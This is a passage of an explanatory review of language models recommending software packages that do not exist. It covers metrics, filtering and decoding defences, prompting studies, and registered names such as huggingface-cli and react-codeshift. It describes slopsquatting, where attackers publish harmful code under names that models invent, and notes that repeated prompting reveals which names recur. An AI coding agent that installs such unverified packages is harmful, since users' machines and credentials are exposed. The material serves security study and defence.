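# Hallucinated and wrong library recommendations from language models, and the filters that catch them

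## Package names, the ways a model gets them wrong, and where a filter can act

Language models write code that depends on libraries, which are software packages published by other people. The model picks the libraries, and sometimes it picks one that does not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. A programmer who follows the advice usually gets an error message and loses a few minutes. But almost anyone can publish a package under the invented name, so an attacker can put harmful code there and wait for a model to recommend it to someone else. This attack is called slopsquatting. A model can also give a real name in the wrong place, or a real name that leads to the wrong project. A program that checks the model's answers can catch some of these errors much more easily than others.

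### Packages, registries and installers

A package is a unit of software that a programmer can fetch by name. A registry is the public index of packages for one language, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, RubyGems for Ruby or crates.io for Rust. An installer is the program that fetches packages. The usual one for Python is pip. The command `pip install numpy` makes pip find the project numpy in PyPI, download it and put it where Python code can use it.

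Most packages depend on other packages, which the installer also fetches. In *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems*, Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues (2019) mapped these links around the start of 2019. Among packages with any links, the average npm package had about 87 direct and indirect dependencies, and the average PyPI package had about 7. Installing one package that a model names can therefore bring a good deal of other people's code onto a machine.

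*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the npm registry held about 4.2 million package names and PyPI about 857,000. It adds that anyone with an email address can upload to either, and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. PyPI's project pages describe it as a repository for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them". Many packages also run a script during installation, so harmful code can act before the programmer uses the package. Vaidya and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which an npm account published lookalikes of popular packages, including crossenv, an imitation of cross-env. The installation scripts sent the victim's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access tokens, to the attacker.

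A Python package has an install name, which goes to pip, and at least one import name, which appears in the code. The two often match, as with numpy, but they can differ. The package opencv-python is imported as cv2, and Pillow, an image library that began as a modified copy of an older one, kept the older library's import name, PIL. The Python Packaging User Guide, in *Distribution package vs. import package*, explains that PyPI enforces no relationship between the two names. Install names are unique within PyPI, but several packages may share an import name. The guide therefore cautions against seeing `import foo` in some code and blindly installing foo, since that may fetch an unintended or even malicious package. The maintainers of beautifulsoup4, which is imported as bs4, keep a dummy package called bs4 on PyPI so that nobody else can take the name.

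### How a model arrives at a name

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, using the text so far and its weights, the numbers learned in training. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Nothing in this loop checks a package registry unless someone has connected a search tool. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that the model chooses a dependency from its parametric memory (whatever its weights retain from training), not from verified package metadata.

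*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with a request for Python code that makes a password safe to store. The answer begins by importing securehashlib, a package that nobody had published. Each fragment of the name follows plausibly from the one before. Python has a module called hashlib, and "secure" is a natural word to put in front of it, given the request. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of google-protobuf, which a model may suggest to someone who wants the data format Protocol Buffers. The two words often appear together because google.protobuf is the correct path inside Python code, but the install name is different.

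Joseph Spracklen, whose group ran the first large study of the problem, described the mechanism to a journalist for *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, an article in Communications of the ACM. The list of real packages is finite, so a model can choose opening tokens that no valid name begins with. In the same article, Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, points to training, in which models learn to always say something and rarely learn to say that they don't know.

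Models seem to produce invented package names even when they are limited to highly probable tokens. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) discarded the less likely tokens in several ways, and the rate of invented names rose slightly. For some prompts, the invented name may be the model's most probable answer rather than an unlucky draw.

Readers can't easily tell real package names from invented ones, because the model generates both in the same way and they look alike. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was asked for Python packages to work with the tools of ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. The model listed cffi and iris, which are on PyPI, along with ecmwfr and pyeawr, which are not. (There is a package called ecmwfr for the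 R language.) The code around an invented name is usually grammatical, so people discover the mistake only when they install the package or run the program.

### Three forms of error

A nonexistent name, which is a package hallucination in the strict sense, matches no package in the registry of the language the user asked about. A mismatched name is real but used in the wrong role, such as an import name where pip needs an install name, or a JavaScript package in a Python answer. An unverified name is in the registry, but nobody has checked that it leads to the project the model's answer seems to refer to, or that the project is trustworthy. It may be fine, or it may be like the RubyGems package langchain, which Krishna and colleagues noticed appears unconnected to the well-known LangChain project. The official Ruby package is langchainrb.

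The categories overlap. A JavaScript package name in a Python answer is mismatched, and if PyPI has no project by that name, it is also nonexistent for pip. Spracklen and colleagues counted such cases as hallucinations, and 8.7% of the distinct hallucinated Python names in their data were valid npm names.

Studies define a hallucinated package name differently, which changes what their percentages mean. Spracklen and colleagues used the simplest rule, counting a name as a hallucination if it was missing from a list of all names in the registry, downloaded in January 2024. Djire and colleagues object that this rule miscounts modules such as json, os and math, which come with Python and so appear in no registry. They add the standard library to the list and report that leaving it out can inflate a Python hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. But the size of that error must depend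 on how a study extracts names, since Churilov, who reused much of Spracklen's method, found no standard-library modules among the candidates.

Krishna and colleagues also count an existing package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, reasoning that the model cannot have learned the name. Churilov checks whether the package existed when the model wrote the answer. A package registered between the cutoff and the answer is therefore a hallucination for Krishna and colleagues but a correct name for Churilov. For Go, whose programmers fetch code from web addresses, *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) instead tests whether the address in the command is reachable.

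*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest definition of hallucination. It includes invented functions, invented parameters and wrong data types, as long as the code contradicts what a library contains. It excludes syntax errors because they break the rules of the language rather than contradict a fact about the world. Under this definition, an answer that correctly names numpy but calls a function numpy lacks contains a hallucination, though a study of package names would not count it.

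### One answer, name by name

Suppose a user wants a Python program that accepts photographs from people with password-protected accounts, and the model's answer lists five packages to install: opencv-python, skimage, json, securehashlib and cross-env. The table gives the label for each name and what pip would do if it were run on that name alone.

| Name | Label | What pip does |
|---|---|---|
| opencv-python | correct install name | downloads and installs it |
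| skimage | mismatched: the import name of scikit-image | downloads a placeholder, runs its setup script, stops with an error |
| json | mismatched: a module that comes with Python | finds nothing and stops |
| securehashlib | nonexistent | finds nothing and stops, for as long as nobody registers the name |
| cross-env | mismatched: a JavaScript package | searches PyPI only, so it finds nothing or fetches an unrelated project |

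The name skimage is on PyPI as a single file of 757 bytes. *Projects*, from Ecosyste.ms, lists it as a dummy package that points to scikit-image, with 36,229 downloads in a month. Some of those downloads are probably automated, but people clearly do install skimage when they want scikit-image. Output that a user posted in the forum thread *ModuleNotFoundError for skimage* shows pip downloading the file and starting its setup script, which halts with a message to install scikit-image instead. The placeholder is harmless, but pip ran its code before the installation failed, and would have done the same for a hostile package.

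Nobody can register json on PyPI, because PyPI blocks names that clash with standard-library modules, as its *Common questions* page explains. A beginner who tried to install it, in the thread *Error installing json file on chromebook*, got a message that pip had found no matching distribution. Trying to install securehashlib would produce the same error, but only until somebody registers that name. A program that has only checked that opencv-python, the one correct entry, exists on PyPI still hasn't verified the name.

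### Counting the errors

Let a study send $N$ prompts to a model. Answer $i$ recommends $g_i$ packages, of which $h_i$ are hallucinations. The package hallucination rate (PHR) in its usual form, the micro version, pools all the names:

$$\text{micro-PHR} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

The macro version computes a rate for each answer and then takes the average, with an answer that names no packages counting as 0:

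$$\text{macro-PHR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{g_i}$$

A different measure ignores how many bad names an answer contains and asks only whether it has any:

$$\text{share of answers affected} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } h_i \geq 1}{N}$$

Under the rule of Djire and colleagues, json is valid. If PyPI has no project called cross-env, the answer above has 2 hallucinations among 5 names, and a second answer that recommends only numpy has 0 in 1. Across the two answers, micro-PHR is 2/6, or 33%. Macro-PHR is the average of 40% and 0%, which is 20%. The share of answers affected is 1 in 2, or 50%. If researchers overlook the standard library and count json as a hallucination too, the figures become 50%, 30% and 50%. In neither case does skimage count as a hallucination, since the name is in the registry.

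Micro-PHR gives more weight to answers that list many packages, while macro-PHR weights every answer equally. The share of answers affected is perhaps closest to what a user wants to know, which is how often an answer needs repair. Krishna and colleagues call this share the package hallucination rate, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Spracklen and colleagues, who use micro-PHR.

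Refusals can also lower some of these rates without the model getting any better at naming packages. If a third prompt in the example gets no packages, micro-PHR stays at 33%, but macro-PHR falls to 13% and the share of answers affected falls to 33%. Of the five models that Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per name and the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

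### Before, during and after generation

One can act on these errors before the model writes, while it writes, or once it has finished.

Methods applied before generation aim to make correct names more probable, but invented names remain possible. Retrieval looks up relevant packages and adds their names to the prompt, which might lead the model to recommend scikit-image to the user in the example. Retraining adjusts the weights using examples of valid recommendations. Model editing makes more targeted changes to the weights. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* treats the problem as an unreliable boundary between valid and invented names and tries to sharpen it.

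Constrained decoding can rule out a name during generation. Liu and colleagues observe that validity is decidable because a registry is a finite list. Once the model has begun an install command, their program checks whether each candidate token would leave a string that can still become a listed name. If not, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The name may end only where a complete listed name ends. With PyPI as the list, the model could begin writing securehashlib but would have to switch to a real package's name before the end. It could still write skimage, because that name is listed. The method needs access to the model's scores at every step, which people who use a commercial model over the internet generally do not have.

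A post-processing filter needs only the finished text, so it works with any model. It has to extract the package names, check them, and then delete the bad ones, correct them, flag them for the user or send the answer back for another try. An install command gives the install name directly, but an import statement gives only the import name, and a filter that confuses the two will reject correct code. The filter needs a table that maps import names such as skimage to install names, and a list of standard library modules so that it doesn't flag json. In self-refinement, the model checks and rewrites its own answer. Djire and colleagues class this as a post-generation method, while Spracklen and colleagues group it with the pre-generation methods, although it begins with a finished draft.

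Spracklen and colleagues are sceptical of filters that only compare names with the registry, because an attacker can register an invented name and so add it to the list. This objection is strong, but it also applies to other methods. Constrained decoding with the same list would let the attacker's package through, and retrieval from an unvetted registry could even lead a model to recommend it. Protection in each case depends on who compiled the list, and Liu and colleagues allow for a curated allow-list of approved packages in place of the full registry.

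## Prompting experiments: how often models name packages that do not exist

Most of what researchers know about package hallucination comes from experiments in which they send a model thousands of programming questions, collect the package names it gives and look up each name in a list of real packages. Published rates run from well under 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model, the wording of the questions and what the researchers count.

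### Sixteen models from 2023 and early 2024

Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known of these experiments at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. The team picked the models in January 2024 from the top of EvalPlus, a leaderboard for code correctness. Three were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and 13 were open models such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a summary for general readers, already describes these models as dated, and current coding assistants may have quite different hallucination rates.

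Each model received about 19,200 prompts for Python, and 14 of the 16 received the same number for JavaScript, which produced 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. For the other half, Llama-2 70B wrote coding tasks, each based on the description of one of the most downloaded packages in each registry.

Instead of reading import statements, the team collected package names in three ways:

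1. They searched each answer for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, which the prompt had not requested.
2. They showed the model its own code and asked which packages it needed, as a user might after an error message.
3. They gave the model the original question again and asked which packages would help to solve it.

They then checked every name the models had given against their January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages. Of the 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the lists. Counting repeats once, the models had invented 205,474 names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.1% for CodeLlama 7B. All 14 models that answered in both languages did worse in JavaScript, where CodeLlama 7B reached 35.7%.

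Spracklen and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because attackers may already have registered some of the invented names. But the missing standard-library modules, which Djire and colleagues later corrected for, inflate the figures. An earlier test by Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, found much higher rates for GPT-4 (22.2%, against 4.05% here) and GPT-3.5 (24.2%, against 5.76%). The models were roughly the same in both tests, so the change of method accounts for a four- or fivefold difference.

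The commercial models did much better than the open ones, but the comparison is imperfect. All three commercial models came from one company, and the team ran every open model in quantized form, compressed by storing the weights less precisely. They considered the effect on accuracy negligible, and many people who run models on their own machines use quantized versions. But later experiments with Go commands suggest that heavy quantization can make invented names far more common.

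An invented package name is most dangerous in an install command, because the user can paste the command straight into a terminal. Under 5% of the Python names came from such commands, about 55,000 of 1.2 million by the counts in the paper's full results. Of those, 13.8% were missing from PyPI, compared with 16.1% of all the Python names. Models therefore invent names in unprompted install commands too, but the headline rates mostly describe lists that the researchers asked for.

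The wording of the prompts may have affected the results. The second prompt allowed the reply "None" only if there was no code to look at, and the third required the reply to begin with the name of a package. A model that followed these instructions therefore had to list something even when a program needed only Python's standard library. This doesn't happen when a user asks for a program and receives one without any recommended packages.

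Fifteen of the 16 models invented a larger share of Python package names on the Stack Overflow questions than on the tasks made from package descriptions. For Mistral 7B, the shares were 30.7% and 14.5%. One likely reason is that at least one real package fits any task written from a package description, whereas many Stack Overflow questions need no package at all. Experiments that use only synthetic tasks may therefore miss some of the difficulty of real questions. The Stack Overflow figures may also be too high, because forcing a model to list packages does the most harm when none is needed.

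### Which invented names come back

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model will give it again. Spracklen and colleagues tested how often this happens with four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). They drew 500 prompts that had already produced an invented Python name and sent each one ten more times. 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats, 39% never came back, and 18% came back in some of them. Anyone can therefore identify the names a model gives consistently by repeating a prompt a few times.

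There are two reasons to be careful with the 43%. The sample included only names that had already appeared once, which favors names that a model gives often. Temperature may also have raised the figure. It controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. In the main experiment, the code prompts ran at 0.7 but the package questions ran at 0.01, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If the repeats kept 0.01 for the package questions, some of the recurrence came from the low temperature.

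In the experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output, even though the set included three GPT models, several versions of CodeLlama and three of DeepSeek. To exploit one of these names, an attacker needs to know which model the victims use. The remaining 19% are perhaps better targets, since registering one name would cover users of several models.

Raising the temperature made all four models invent package names more often. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models, tested at temperatures up to 5, gave more invented names than real ones at the highest settings. But most services run at about 0.7 to 1, so a user has little to gain by turning the temperature down. The models still invented names at 0, which fits the team's other finding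 that discarding unlikely tokens didn't help.

The team split the prompts into those about questions or packages popular during 2023 and those about earlier ones. In Python, all 16 models had a higher rate of nonexistent packages on the recent set, by 10% on average. Some of those prompts may have called for packages newer than the model's training data.

Models that named more distinct packages tended to have higher hallucination rates. The GPT models kept to a smaller set of well-known packages and had the best scores for code quality. Spracklen and colleagues take this as a sign that caution about packages need not reduce code quality. But this is only a correlation among a few models, and a model that has learned more about programming might be more cautious and write better code without one causing the other.

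Two explanations for the invented names turned out to account for very little. One was that models remember packages that have since disappeared. The team found 12,871 packages that had been available between 2020 and 2022 and were no longer on PyPI. The models gave only 133 of them, which is 0.17% of the 76,489 distinct invented Python names. (It is not 0.17% of the deleted packages, as one sentence of the paper seems to suggest. That share would be about 1%.)

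The other was confusion between languages. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% were valid on npm. Eight other registries together, including those for R, Rust and Ruby, accounted for less than 1%. The npm figure may overstate the confusion, because a plausible name made up for Python has a fair chance of matching an npm package by accident. The team counted 5.1 million packages on npm, nearly nine times as many as on PyPI.

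### What the edit distances measure

In the same study, Spracklen and colleagues compared each invented Python name with the most similar real one using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The nearest real name was 1 or 2 edits away for 13.4% of the invented names, 3 to 5 edits away for 37.9%, and 6 or more edits away for 48.6%.

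Nobody went through the names to decide how each had arisen, so these bands do not show causes. The paper offers only a loose interpretation, in which a distance of 3 to 5 suggests a shared root word and a larger one suggests little in common. Retellings often misreport the bands as 13% typing errors, 38% conflations of two real packages and about half pure inventions, none of which the paper measured.

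Spelling alone cannot show whether a wrong package name is a typing error. *HFuzzer* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o recommended `pip install pywt` for a program that transforms images. The program needed PyWavelets, which is imported as pywt. The two names are six edits apart, but pywt is only one edit from PyJWT, an unrelated package for handling web login tokens. A comparison with the nearest package name would therefore class pywt as a typing error, although the model had given the import name.

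Attackers have long registered slight misspellings of real packages, a method called typosquatting. More than 86% of the invented names differed from every real name by at least three edits, so an attacker who tried only one- and two-letter variants would miss most of them and would have to prompt the models to find them.

### Counting answers instead of names

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models in three programming languages and reported that 0.22% to 46.15% of answers included packages that do not exist. The 5.2% and 21.7% above are shares of package names rather than answers, so the figures can't be compared directly. The rate varied with the language, the size of the model and how specific the request was. Models with higher scores on HumanEval, a standard code-generation test, tended to invent packages in fewer answers, which agrees with what Spracklen's team saw in the GPT models.

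Zhao and colleagues counted answers as well, but they went looking for failures. Their program, HFuzzer, borrows from fuzzing, in which a tester feeds software a large number of varied inputs to see which ones break it. It works in rounds:

1. One model, the tester, extracts short phrases from the descriptions of popular Python packages.
2. HFuzzer draws three phrases, such as "HTTP/2 requests", "handle" and "styled HTML page", and the tester writes a coding task around them.
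3. The model under test writes the program and then, in a second step, the commands to install what the program uses.
4. HFuzzer looks up the packages and adjusts the odds of each phrase. Phrases that have just led to new invented names keep more of their weight.

The team used nine models as both testers and targets, and ran 1,000 rounds for each of the 81 pairs. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B had the lowest error rates, between 0.26% and 0.66% of answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 9.82% and Mistral 7B had 16.47%. Standard-library modules did not count as errors. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was low partly because it often refused to write code for tasks that other models accepted. The other three low rates are more impressive, given that the procedure is designed to provoke errors.

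In a closer look at GPT-4o, the team ran 10,000 rounds and found 46 distinct invented names. In 12 cases the code was wrong, as when the model imported flask_livereload instead of livereload. In the other 34, the code imported the right module and only the install command was wrong, as with pywt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that current models may be more error-prone when they help set up a programming environment than when they write the program. This suggestion rests on one model and 46 names, but a test that checked only the code would have missed about three quarters of these errors.

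All nine models recommended pkg_resources, which is a module inside the setuptools package and has no listing of its own. More than half of the models also shared a handful of other names. Models often built names from technical terms in the task. When a request mentioned JSON Web Tokens, for example, DeepSeek-Coder recommended jsonwebtoken, which is a JavaScript package. Names like these already exist outside the model, for example in an import statement or another language's registry, which may be why several models produce the same one. Names without such a source are presumably more common among the 81% that Spracklen's team found in only one model.

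### Go commands and Rust source code

In Go, a package's name is a web address, often that of a GitHub repository. *Secure or Suspect?* asked five Qwen models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for the commands to install Go packages. The prompts came from 5,435 Stack Overflow questions, 974 tasks adapted from a Python test set and 1,746 paraphrased descriptions of known Go packages. Each model ran at full precision and quantized to 8 and 4 bits per weight.

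At full precision, the smallest model gave an unreachable address 40.6% of the time on the Stack Overflow questions and 53.6% on the adapted tasks. Quantization to 8 bits changed most rates by no more than a few percentage points. At 4 bits, the smallest model's rate on the adapted tasks rose to 98.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on the Stack Overflow questions fell from 34.0% to 10.2%. The study does not explain this drop.

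These rates are approximate. Go can sometimes fetch a package from an address that the study counted as unreachable, so some of the "invented" packages may have been real. Most of the invented addresses looked like real ones, with github.com followed by a plausible user and project name. Anyone can open a GitHub account under an unused name, so an attacker could claim many of these addresses.

*Secure or Suspect?* also checked the packages that did exist against OSV, a public database of known security flaws. For the smallest model on the Stack Overflow questions, 12.5% of these packages had at least one known flaw. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 12.9% at full precision to 19.6% at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version had a lower hallucination rate.

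*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) covers the newest commercial models in this group of studies. The researchers gave 2,794 coding tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three open models, then extracted 48,494 names of crates, as Rust packages are called, from the resulting code. Of these names, 22.2% were not in their list of crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.2%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.9%. The open models did slightly better on average than the commercial ones.

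The best models of 2025 had rates several times higher here than GPT-4 had in Python, but this almost certainly doesn't mean that they hallucinated packages that much more often. The study counted names in source code, and naming a crate there doesn't download anything. A Rust project fetches only what its manifest, a file called Cargo.toml, lists. Zheng and colleagues say this and present their rate as a measure of confusion in the code. They also report that 45% of the errors were modules of existing libraries that the models had treated as separate crates.

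The rate looks too high even as a measure of confusion. The five most frequent "hallucinated crates" were thread, duration, tokenstream, ordering and vecdeque, all of which belong to Rust's own libraries. The study treats whatever comes before a double colon as a possible crate name, so it may have flagged a lot of correct code. For example, a Rust program can declare `use std::time::Duration` and then correctly write `Duration::from_secs(5)` without any external crate. The next five names were trefcell, tu32, ttcplistener, thashset and tpoll. These look like the ordinary Rust types RefCell, u32, TcpListener, HashSet and Poll with a stray t in front, perhaps left over from a tab character, and it is hard to believe that several models wrote them independently.

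Such a fault would also explain why model size and temperature barely affected the rate. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 20.4% with 0.5 billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. Raising the larger version's temperature from 0 to 5 changed its rate by less than half a percentage point, whereas Spracklen's open models did much worse at such settings. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Rust is different because models have seen less of it in training. But misreading code at a steady rate would also produce results that barely change. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often the 2025 models recommend crates that don't exist.

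### Eight small models in four languages

Djire and colleagues provide the most systematic recent figures, though only for small models. They tested eight open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn the description of each language's 1,000 most popular packages into coding instructions, one per package, for a total of 4,000 prompts. Each model had to reply with only a list of packages. The team ran all the prompts three times and checked the names against the standard libraries and the package registries as of 4 March 2026.

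The table gives the share of recommended names that did not exist, in percent, when the models ran without any defence.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 7.6 | 24.9 | 18.6 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.1 | 14.6 | 28.2 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 12.6 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 44.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 33.7 | 27.6 |
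| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.1 | 33.7 | 53.9 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 35.6 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 63.1 | 47.9 |

In each of the three families with two models, the larger model did better by 18 to 20 points. Across families, larger models did not always do better. Llama, the largest model here, did worse than Gemma, which has half as many parameters. Ruby and Rust were generally harder than Python and JavaScript. Every model in Spracklen's data did worse in JavaScript than in Python, but here the two languages are closer, and three of the eight models did better in JavaScript.

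The figures for the weakest models depend heavily on long lists. Qwen 1.5B gave 100,896 names, of which 48,330 were invented. Djire and colleagues report a micro-PHR of 47.9% for this model but a macro-PHR of only 30.0%, because its longer answers tended to contain a larger share of invented names. Someone who asks such a model an ordinary question and gets a short answer is less likely to be given an invented name than the table suggests.

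Each task came from a popular package, which made the tasks easier because a suitable answer always existed and had probably appeared often in the training data. But the instruction to reply only with a list made them harder, since it left no obvious way to answer that the standard library was enough. Djire and colleagues note that nobody checked the synthetic tasks against questions that programmers really ask.

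They also tested prompts in which the user supplies the invented name. They collected names that models had made up for Python and JavaScript, confirmed that these were absent from PyPI and npm, and wrote prompts that told the model to install and use them. Gemma 4B's rate in Python rose from 12.1% to 77.2%. Mistral 7B, the best model in the ordinary test, rose to between 46.6% and 76.6%, depending on the language. The only rate that fell was Qwen 1.5B's in Rust, which had started at 63.1%.

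A model told to use a nonexistent package unsurprisingly writes its name. The model is failing to object rather than inventing a name, so a high rate of these errors is weak evidence about ordinary recommendations. But people do misremember package names or copy them from unreliable pages, and these small models would mostly have gone along with the mistake. Krishna and colleagues, who also put fictional packages into prompts, call errors of this kind induced hallucinations.

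### From test prompts to users

Three of the experiments tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, using different designs and getting different results. In Python, Spracklen's team found that 16.6% of the names it recommended were missing from PyPI. Djire and colleagues, who also counted standard library names as real, found 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues, who had the model write a program first and then asked only for that program's packages, found an invented name in 5.7% of answers. None of these is the model's true rate, because the rate depends on how the model is asked.

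Most published rates are for models that are old, small or both. Liu and colleagues published their tests of constrained decoding in February 2026, but the five models they used came out between August 2023 and September 2024, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Small models are reasonable for testing defences because they make plenty of mistakes, fit on one graphics card and allow the access to internals that some defences need, but they are a poor basis for claims about the assistants that most programmers use. Churilov's 2026 study, which covered GPT-5.4-mini among other models, is more relevant to those assistants.

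The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in HFuzzer suggest that capable models had become much better at avoiding invented package names by the end of 2024. A low rate might still matter. Spracklen and colleagues argue that if assistants produce tens of millions of code completions a day, even a fraction of a percent would mean tens of thousands of invented packages. This assumes that every completion recommends a package, and many surely don't, so the real number is probably lower. But an attacker needs only one name that models invent reliably, and an average rate doesn't show how many such names remain.

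These experiments also examine only the model's answer. Spracklen's team and *Secure or Suspect?* both assume that the user installs whatever the model names, but some users will check the project's page first, and others will see an error and ask again. Counting names in answers doesn't show how many people do either. Spracklen and colleagues considered publishing empty packages on PyPI under some of the invented names, which would have shown whether anyone downloaded them. They decided against it because it would have misled users and undermined the registry's integrity.

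## Field observations: invented names that were registered, copied and installed

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, had already run the experiment that Spracklen's team decided against. In December 2023 he put an empty package on PyPI under a name that language models kept recommending, to see whether anyone would install it.

### The huggingface-cli package

Models kept suggesting `pip install huggingface-cli`, which would fail because PyPI had no project by that name. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, does make a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, but it comes with the `huggingface_hub` package, and the correct command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`.

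Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), describes finding the name during a test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Cohere's Coral. The test used 47,803 how-to questions about five programming platforms, and the prompt told the models to admit it if they didn't know the answer. (Lanyado's own figures for invented packages are 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5. They sometimes appear the wrong way round.)

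In three months the empty package got more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024) reports that by February the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba research project, included the wrong command. Lanyado searched GitHub and found several large companies that used or recommended the package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face itself used the wrong name in one of its projects and removed it when Lanyado pointed this out.

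That last detail makes the case harder to interpret, because users type the command huggingface-cli, and anyone, including people at Hugging Face, might guess that the package has the same name. Nobody has shown that a model wrote the line in Alibaba's instructions. According to the DeepLearning.AI item, it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes.

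Registering the name also removed the only warning, the error message, so a mistake in a project's instructions could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What 30,000 downloads can mean

A download count is the number of requests for a file, many of them automated. Mirrors copy the registry, and security scanners fetch new packages to inspect them. Build systems may reinstall everything a project needs each time someone changes its code, so a single project can account for hundreds of downloads.

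To estimate how much of the traffic came from scanners, Lanyado uploaded a second package called blabladsa123. Nobody would ask for that name, so its downloads should come almost entirely from programs that fetch whatever is new. This was a sensible control, but Lanyado doesn't give its download count or explain how he used it in the estimate. The DeepLearning.AI item gives a total of more than 15,000 downloads between December and March, half of Lanyado's figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

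The control also fails to exclude repeated automated installs and downloads by people who guessed the name without a model's help. A build system that reinstalls huggingface-cli every night has no reason to install blabladsa123, so its downloads all look authentic. Separating out the people who guessed would require a different control, a wrong name that people find just as tempting but models don't suggest. The placeholder skimage, which people can install through ordinary confusion over names, gets more downloads in a month than huggingface-cli got in three. A high download count alone therefore doesn't show that models caused the downloads.

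### The react-codeshift package

The second case involves far fewer downloads, but there is better evidence that a model made up the name. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, was looking for npx commands that point to packages nobody has published. The tool npx runs a program from an npm package and offers to fetch the package first if it isn't on the machine. *npx Confusion* describes the ordinary documentation problem that started the search. In July 2025 the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, said to run `npx mikro-orm-esm`, but npm had no such package.

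When Eriksen extended the search to GitHub, react-codeshift appeared repeatedly. The name looks like a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift, which makes automated changes to JavaScript code, and react-codemod, which does the same for programs built with the React library. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, reports registering the unclaimed name on 14 January 2026, by which time 237 repositories referred to it.

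Eriksen traced all of them to a single change to one repository on 17 October 2025, which added 47 "agent skills" written by a language model. A skill is a text file of instructions for a coding agent, a program in which a model writes code and runs commands. At least two of the skills told the agent to run react-codeshift and gave plausible paths to files inside the package. About 100 other repositories were forks, or copies, that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. The 237 repositories are therefore better evidence of how easily one mistake spreads than of how often models make it.

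react-codeshift got about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says that a package nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. By this standard, the 12 later downloads came from people or programs looking for the package. Eriksen attributes them to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but they could also have come from people who pasted the command, or from another researcher who had noticed the name.

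If new packages on PyPI get anything like the background traffic in Eriksen's baseline, scanners account for very little of Lanyado's 30,000 downloads. Most of the remaining doubt is about how many came from repeated builds or from people guessing the name.

The invented command first appeared in a skill called react-modernization. When Snyk audited a skill of that name on 7 March (*react-modernization*, 2026), the file called the real jscodeshift, so somebody seems to have corrected the original. Forks don't update automatically, so old copies may still contain the invented command.

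### Slopsquatting and the logs of failed lookups

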